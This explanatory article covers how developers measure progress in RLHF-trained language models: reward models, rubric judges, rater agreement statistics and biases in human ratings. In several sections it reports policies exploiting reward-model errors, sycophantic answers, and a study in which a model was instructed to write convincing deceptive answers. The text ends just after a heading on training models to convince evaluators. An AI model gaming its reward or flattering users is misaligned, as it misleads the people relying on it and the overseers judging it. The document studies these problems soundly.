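# Human evaluation and automated proxies: how to tell whether an aligned language model has improved

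## What counts as an improvement in an aligned model, and who judges it?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. An aligned model, in this practical sense, is one that has had this further training.

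Developers usually claim that each new version of a model is better than the last. They can check the answer to a sum or a short programming task, but a letter of condolence or a summary of a long report has no answer key. "Better" then has to mean better in a person's judgement, or by the score of a program used in that person's place. Much of the difficulty in measuring progress comes from replacing human judges with programs, which first happens in training.

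### How preference training works

The standard alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system, called the policy, by trial and reward. Here the policy is the language model. In an early application to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four candidate texts. OpenAI's later project to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT shows the full sequence of steps.

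Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the starting model. The contractors then ranked several answers from the team's models to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. This second network gives each answer to a prompt a single score, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. In the last step, the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, generated answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. People don't rate any answers during this step, but they do so again when the developers want new comparisons or an evaluation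 of the result.

A formula links the comparisons to the scores. If r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by training it to reduce a loss, which for each human choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave that choice. The loss is 0.31 for a choice given 73% and 1.31 for one given 27%, so training adjusts the scores most in response to confident mistakes.

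Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged zero. Differences between scores do translate into predicted choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converted these differences into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, at about 174 Elo points to one point of reward, and treated rewards, Elo ratings and win fractions as conceptually interchangeable. The conversion is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions for the answers being compared.

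It also assumes that every answer has a place on one scale, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a modelling assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those choices. If half of the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the scores come out nearly equal, which hides the disagreement.

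The reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers, mostly from the starting model and similar models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score may exploit that model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate the divergence, they sample answers from the policy, calculate how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the policy typically makes its own answers a hundred times more probable than the starting model did, the divergence is about 4.6. The divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved, but not whether it has improved.

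Training then raises

reward score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the second term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. The price varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100, so the penalty stayed under a tenth of a point, and they suspected they could have done without it. (Many papers call the starting model the "reference policy". It has nothing to do with the reference model of an evaluation, which is the rival whose answers raters compare with the policy's.)

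The early projects differed in whose preferences the reward model was meant to predict. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by the researchers' own judgement, then trained and monitored their raters to match it. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Their contractors liked the results, but the same training lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop they could reduce by mixing in some further pretraining.

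### What developers reward in 2025 and 2026

RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 is now one source of reward among several. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics with a known solution or code with a test suite, developers often reward correctness directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-trained reward models as applicable to almost any task but potentially opaque, and checkable rewards as reliable but limited to tasks with an outcome that software can verify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even on those tasks, developers must still decide how much to reward a correct answer and whether to reward style and length as well.

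For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of weighted criteria for a given prompt. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted or trained to grade answers, scores the answer on each criterion, and in the simplest scheme the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advice to seek urgent care and two for plain language. A person can read the criteria and see where an answer lost points, which a reward model's single number doesn't show. Human preferences now enter through the wording of the criteria and the judge's interpretation of them, rather than through thousands of recorded choices.

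According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify when training its V4 models. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with the policy itself. The policy grades answers using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to write. The company reports that this makes scoring very robust with only a small amount of human annotation. But because the same network writes and grades the answers, a blind spot in one role is likely to carry over to the other.

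Commercial developers combine such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written behaviour guidelines, and whether users like the answers. That update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that every signal "has its quirks". The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

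Each of these signals is a proxy, a measure that developers use in place of the quality they care about. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rubrics add structure but "remain proxy objectives". Test suites come closest to measuring the intended quality directly, but a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain.

### Four measures of progress

Developers use much the same evaluators again to judge whether training worked. The oldest method is human comparison, in which raters see two answers to the same prompt, ideally without knowing which model produced which, and say which is better. Frontier developers still use it. To compare V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek had annotators judge outputs blind on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, arguing that automated metrics usually miss what makes such work good. The set is small, so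 each task accounts for more than three percentage points of the result.

Developers mostly summarise comparisons as a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats another's. People, an LLM judge or a reward model can decide which answer is better. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. DeepSeek's result of 63% was a "non-loss rate", which counts ties in the company's favour. The win rate also depends on the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but they preferred the same InstructGPT model only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

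An LLM judge replaces the raters with a language model that reads both answers and picks one. It is fast and costs little, so a developer can run it on every candidate version. The reward score is even easier to obtain because the reward model already exists. The developer runs it on the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and averages the scores. Developers tend to use these automated measures often and human evaluation rarely. Before a launch, OpenAI starts with automated test sets, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness, then has its own staff try the model, and finally runs a trial with a small number of real users.

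### Three verdicts on Llama 2

An older case shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. When Meta released Llama 2-Chat, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's ChatGPT using three kinds of evaluator. Both models are long out of date, but few developers have published their measures side by side so openly.

Meta's annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers, in weekly batches, until the company had over 1.4 million comparisons. Meta combined these with some public preference data to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It needed new batches because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. To save money and time, it chose among several candidates at each round by looking first at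 the rise in reward, and had human raters evaluate only the major versions.

The helpfulness model that made those choices picked the annotators' preferred answer in 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy was 81% on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 55% where they saw hardly any difference. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 59% on the same test without any training for it. Such noisy judgments can still rank two versions correctly, because errors on single prompts average out over hundreds of prompts if they are not all biased in the same direction. An average can also hide a decline in a particular skill. Through qualitative analysis, Touvron and colleagues found that the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse.

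Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from its third version onwards, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Meta warned that these models might favour Llama 2-Chat, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge, swapping the order of the two answers at random. The lead shrank, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Both judges used the same validation set of 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, so the difference in results reflects the judges. One would expect a larger lead under the reward models because they supplied the training signal for Llama 2-Chat, but GPT-4 may also have had biases.

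Human raters were less favorable to the largest Llama 2-Chat model. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt, it won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is a narrow lead however one counts the ties.

GPT-4 probably rated Llama 2-Chat more favorably than human raters did, but the fall from over 60% to 36% doesn't show by how much. The human raters in this comparison judged only helpfulness, on a different and larger set of prompts that included no coding or reasoning. Meta's published GPT-4 win rates also leave out ties, while the 36% is a share of all comparisons, ties included. Without ties, the human figure is a little over half. The human result has weaknesses too. Touvron and colleagues called such evaluation "inherently subjective and noisy", and their raters agreed least on close pairings like this one.

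Meta recognised that a reward score can become less reliable when a model is trained to maximise it. Touvron and colleagues cited Goodhart's law in its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. In RLHF, some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Training raises the probability of both kinds because it uses only the score. Bai and colleagues likewise noted that their policy could exploit any weakness in the reward model to gain reward without getting better in the eyes of human evaluators. If that goes on long enough, the result is overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls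 or falls.

Meta checked in two ways whether its models were merely learning the quirks of its reward models. Three annotators graded answers on a seven-point scale, and reward scores rose broadly in step with their grades. Meta also scored its models with a second, "more general" reward model trained on a variety of public preference datasets, reasoning that gains on this outside model should stop if the policy were only learning quirks. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" and guessed that updating the model in successive rounds might be helping to prevent it. This is mildly reassuring, but they gave no figures for the second check. Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from public datasets, so they may have shared some mistakes with the outside model, and a policy that exploited those mistakes would have scored better on both.

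The case leaves open which evaluator was right about Llama 2-Chat, because the human raters, whose judgments are the accepted standard, disagreed among themselves and judged different prompts. It also leaves open whether a score can still measure progress after repeated rounds of training to raise it.

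## How far do human raters agree with one another and with themselves?

Developers check their automated measures against human judgement, so it matters how consistent that judgement is. The simplest test is to give two raters the same pairs of answers and calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where both choose the same answer. Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 73%, which is typical of this work, is slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

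### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, makes this adjustment for any set of labels:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of items by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose they are marking answers as safe or unsafe, and each marks 80% as safe. Chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Raters who both call most answers safe will often agree by chance, so the same 80% agreement is weaker evidence of shared judgement.

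Kappa can become useless when labels are very lopsided. In a check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it knows about a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was zero. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, also reports the percentage of items on which all three human annotators agreed, which was 81%.

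Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, setting p_e to 2π(1 − π) when there are two labels, where π is the average share of one label. In the safe-or-unsafe example, p_e is 32% and the score is 0.71. With evenly used labels, AC1 equals kappa, at 0.60. For the same raw agreement, kappa falls and AC1 rises as labels become lopsided, so a kappa from one project and an AC1 from another are not comparable. The choice between kappa and AC1 matters less for preference comparisons, where developers shuffle the two answers and raters pick each side about equally often. AC2 is a version for ordered scales that gives partial credit for near misses.

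The way a study counts ties can change the agreement rate even more, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas from competing AI systems and could call a tie. They gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

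### What raters achieve in practice

Three early projects published raw agreement rates for the people whose choices trained their models.

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | contractors and researchers, over the training data | 73% ± 3% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | contractors and other contractors, over the training data | 72% |
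| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | researchers and other researchers, on a subset | 73% ± 4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, varied requests | contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, varied requests | contractors who supplied none | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic, conversations | crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% |

The projects selected and managed their raters differently. Stiennon and colleagues kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers often enough during paid training, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. They also left out comparisons where either side was indifferent. Anthropic didn't select raters on agreement, and its figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were an unusually poor sample. Careful selection probably explains some of the difference in agreement, but it can't explain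 all of it, because the second group hired by Ouyang and colleagues didn't take the screening test and still agreed more than the first.

Agreement depends heavily on how far apart the two answers are. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two summaries sampled from the same policy, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time. When they compared a human-written summary with one from a model trained only by imitation, they agreed about 80% of the time. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, picked out two extreme cases from the same dataset. In one, raters split 22 votes evenly between two nearly interchangeable summaries of a question about a road trip. In the other, all 22 votes went to a clear summary of a post about a relationship over a muddled one.

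In Meta's evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, agreement between raters, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was at the lower end for close pairings such as the one with ChatGPT. This makes progress harder to measure, because a new version usually resembles the one it replaces, and raters agree least on close comparisons.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test in which 20 graduate-level students compared every pair of six answers to a question. Different students saw each pair in its two possible orders. Their two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers differed clearly in quality, and on 33.2% when all six were good and similar. On the harder questions, an average of 6.5 verdicts would have had to change to give the consistent ranking that a reward model assumes. Because the verdicts came from several students, these results may reflect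 disagreement among them and don't show that any one student was inconsistent.

Expertise and time don't seem to eliminate disagreement. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and agreed 71% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348), as one would expect if some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. The experts in both studies judged harder material than Stiennon's contractors did, so expertise may still help even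 though the agreement rates are similar.

Discussion raised agreement a good deal. After Stiennon and colleagues had discussed a comparison with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of them had presumably missed a detail that a colleague pointed out, and some may have given in without being persuaded.

Asking narrower questions can increase agreement between raters. Safe RLHF is a variant of RLHF that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Its developers compared two ways of labelling answers from the same round of training. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the original disagreement was probably over how to weigh helpfulness against safety. With separate questions, raters no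 longer make that decision. In Safe RLHF, the developers make it when they choose how much harm to allow during training.

### What random error would do

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each rater misses it with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that e is about 0.16. Each rater errs roughly one time in six.

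If a model truly gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, raters will recognise 84% of its wins and mistakenly award it 16% of its losses, so its measured win rate will be 0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16, or about 57%. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead over 50% by 1 − 2e. This leaves about two thirds of the lead at 73% agreement and about half at Anthropic's 63%. As long as raters do better than guessing, random error shrinks the lead but does not reverse it. To distinguish the smaller lead from an even contest, a developer needs about twice as many comparisons at 73% agreement as with perfect raters, and nearly four times as many at 63%.

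The same arithmetic shows that a model could agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. The team that hired the 16 experts treated the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. If the experts' errors are random, that bound is too low. A model that always found the right answer would match any one expert about 83% of the time, because only the expert would be making mistakes.

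Majority votes provide a partial test of the assumption that raters' errors are independent. If it holds, the majority of three raters should be wrong much less often than a single rater. Stiennon's contractors agreed 72% of the time, so taking the majority of three should raise agreement with the researchers to about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rose to 77%.

Some comparisons are harder than others, and allowing for this weakens the reassuring result, which assumed they were all equally hard. The 65% and 80% agreement among Stiennon's researchers imply error rates of about 23% on the hardest pairs and 11% on the easiest. If model A is narrowly better on 60 prompts out of 100 and model B is clearly better on the other 40, raters with these error rates would credit A with about 46 of its own wins and 5 of B's. That total of 51 nearly erases A's lead. If A's wins were so narrow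 that raters were practically guessing, A would get about 35 and lose. It is debatable whether this result is wrong, since many people would prefer model B, but a win rate from noisy raters does give extra weight to differences they can easily see. This arithmetic also leaves out errors that raters share, which can make them agree on the wrong answer.

### Is the disagreement error at all?

The calculation would come out the same if no rater had made a mistake. Suppose that on every pair 16% of people sincerely prefer the answer that the rest reject. Two raters picked at random will still agree 73% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters will still be more consistent than the vote of one. The model that the majority prefers on 60% of prompts will still have a win rate of 57%. But here 57% correctly measures how often a person drawn from this group would prefer the model, so adjusting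 it back up to 60% would be a mistake.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both be right. But an item may be ambiguous or have more than one right label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The team counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed on the better answer, unless the preferences were all slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was only 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. The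 researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
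| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In a typical dispute over length, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. In a dispute over meaning, the user had told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other produced a command prompt, and neither was a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues noted the same difficulty with their own raters, who had to guess the intentions of users they had never met.

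Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotation errors. The table supports the weaker claim that the answers in disputed pairs usually differ in ways that reasonable people could judge differently. It is weaker evidence of why the raters disagreed, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappa just under 0.6). They also did not have each rater judge the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether a rater who chose the short answer would have chosen the long one the next day.

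This kind of disagreement can be lost when developers turn raters' votes into a reward. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. If votes are evenly split, the two answers should receive nearly equal scores. A policy trained on a score that favours one of them learns to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

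Raters still have a good deal in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other contractors too, although all the contractors came through the same hiring channels and worked from the same instructions.

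### Agreement with oneself

Asking people to repeat a judgment shows how consistent each person is, separately from how much people differ from one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

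These participants were the real users, so they did not have to guess what the question meant, but their slight preferences were still not much more consistent than chance. The sample is small. A move to "about the same" also counts as a change in the 68.0% figure, so fewer than a third of the choices were outright reversals.

The tasks were too different to compare this 68% directly with the 73% at which different people agree, so the two figures can't show whether personal taste adds disagreement beyond each rater's own inconsistency. That would take both measurements on the same items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both for a related task, in which raters scored how similar two answers were. Raters who saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, gave stable scores, but they agreed much less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha,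 another chance-corrected measure, was 0.373 for overall similarity. These raters were applying different standards fairly consistently. It is uncertain whether the same holds for preferences, since raters can judge similarity without preferring either answer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field has been refining ways to combine preferences without checking whether raters have any. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Apparently they had no opinion and answered out of politeness. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why a 90% survival rate attracts more support than a 10% death rate.

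Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes gave the same answer very different scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what stable preference anyone could have about that sentence. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have had real but competing considerations, thinking about fairness on one occasion and evasiveness on the other. The team examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored the identical exchange at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 as absent preferences, 14 as constructed ones, 4 as artefacts such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The team chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so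 the proportions don't show how common absent preferences are in the whole dataset.

Rewording a request also changed some ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about 71% of repeat ratings stayed within 15 points of the first, and about 17% moved by more than 30.

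In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. The inconsistent raters therefore did not err equally in both directions, as they would have to for their errors to average out as in the calculation above. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

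That figure shows that the choice of raters can decide a safety label, but not that the new labels are better. Removing raters at random would also flip some labels where the majority is narrow. Consistency and severity may also be linked partly because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

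They also concede that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that many of the comparisons used in RLHF are like this. The much-better and slightly-better figures from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this, as do the unanimous votes on the muddled summary. The worry is greatest for contested judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, and for close comparisons between good models.

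Not every difference between raters is suspect. Someone who prefers short answers and still prefers them a week later has a genuine preference, even if most raters disagree. Repeating a few comparisons for each rater would help to separate such people from those who are guessing. It would not catch a different problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, in which one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive. Both would pass a repeat test while answering different questions. The remedy is a clearer question, as Safe RLHF found when it split its question in two.

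Discarding disputed or doubtful labels has had mixed results. Stiennon and colleagues found that most of their attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than confident ones but still worth keeping, and excluding the contractors with poorer agreement didn't help. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from the same project. The model trained on the most disputed pairs was by far the worst at predicting new choices, which suggests that those labels were very noisy. But the model trained on a mixture of disputed and agreed pairs did best, ahead of the one trained only on the pairs with the highest agreement. Their explanation is that raters agree most readily when one answer has an obvious fault, and a reward model learns little about good writing from many such pairs.

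## Can people prefer a model that has got worse?

People can prefer the worse model when most raters are swayed in the same direction by some feature of an answer other than its quality, such as a confident tone. This is systematic error, and it can put the worse model ahead, whereas random error mostly shrinks the better model's lead.

Suppose a new version gives a better answer than the old one on 45 prompts out of 100 and a worse answer on 55. On 15 of those 55, the new answer contains a confidently worded mistake, which 80% of raters miss, so they prefer it. On the other 85 prompts raters make only random errors, 16% of the time. With one rater per prompt, the new version's win rate will be

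0.45 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.80 ≈ 56%

The new version wins although it has got worse, and adding raters makes the result more misleading. It wins 58% of comparisons when the majority of three raters decides and 60% when the majority of a very large panel does, because a larger panel reduces random errors but not the errors that raters share. The usual checks on raters would not reveal the problem, since any two of these raters would agree about 72% of the time, which is normal for this work. To detect an error the raters share, a developer needs something from outside the group, such as an answer key or a much more careful evaluator.

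### Confident and agreeable answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied what raters reward when they give a text an overall score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from one to five by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

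The low weight on facts is probably partly due to the work it takes to check them, whereas anyone can see a refusal at a glance. The error checkers also agreed more about refusals (Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), which fits this explanation. The low weight may also be partly an artefact, because regression tends to understate the effect of poorly measured variables.

Asking narrower questions, as the previous section suggested, does not always produce cleaner judgements. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers down for irrelevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which do not depend on the prompt. Apparently a bad first impression affected their judgements on unrelated questions.

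In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. If the researchers' checking was sound, the crowdworkers ranked cautious and ordinary answers the wrong way round on factual errors, but the researchers concede that their checking was not strictly unbiased.

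Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because good answers may simply sound more confident. If raters reward confidence for its own sake, training on their preferences should produce overconfident models. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model whose answers people rated equally good, but the two models differed in many other ways.

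An answer can also win votes by agreeing with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that an answer in a preference dataset was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The model that wrote those convincing answers had been instructed to deceive, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training teaches a model to fool people. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) reports that reward models, too, often give more weight to length or to agreement with the user than to factual correctness, and that unreliable annotators are a major reason.

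Training a model to sound pleasant can also introduce errors that standard tests miss. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote about 3,700 chatbot replies in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same, and trained five models to imitate them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

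Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K, two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Training two of the models on the same conversations to be colder left their accuracy roughly unchanged or improved it, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask anyone which version they preferred. But if users like warmth, as the developers who train for it seem to assume, a warmer model could win a preference test and keep its benchmark scores while giving worse medical advice.

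### What people have heard about the model

Expectations that raters form before using a model can affect how they judge it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people online and had each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, drafting a message for a job application, and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first saw a web page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

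Before starting the tasks, people who expected the stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 among those who expected the weaker one. After three tasks with the real model, the gap was smaller but had not closed. The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, depended on which model people had really used, and the description of the model had no significant effect on it. How a person's opinion of the model changed depended on whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it. The quality of the work did not predict this change.

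The title overstates the case somewhat. Someone who expects little and gets a decent model will raise their rating, so a link between met expectations and changed opinions is not very surprising. GPT-5's grades were also noisy. Their correlation with human grades was only about 0.30, the same as between two humans, and this noise could hide a real link between the quality of a model's work and people's opinions of it.

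Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards partly measures expectations. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in their experiment compared two models side by side. Hiding the models' names removes much of the problem, but thumbs-up buttons and satisfaction surveys don't do this. If a developer announces a new version as its best yet, ratings may rise even if the model has not changed, or fall if the announcement promised too much.

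### Training a model to convince its evaluators

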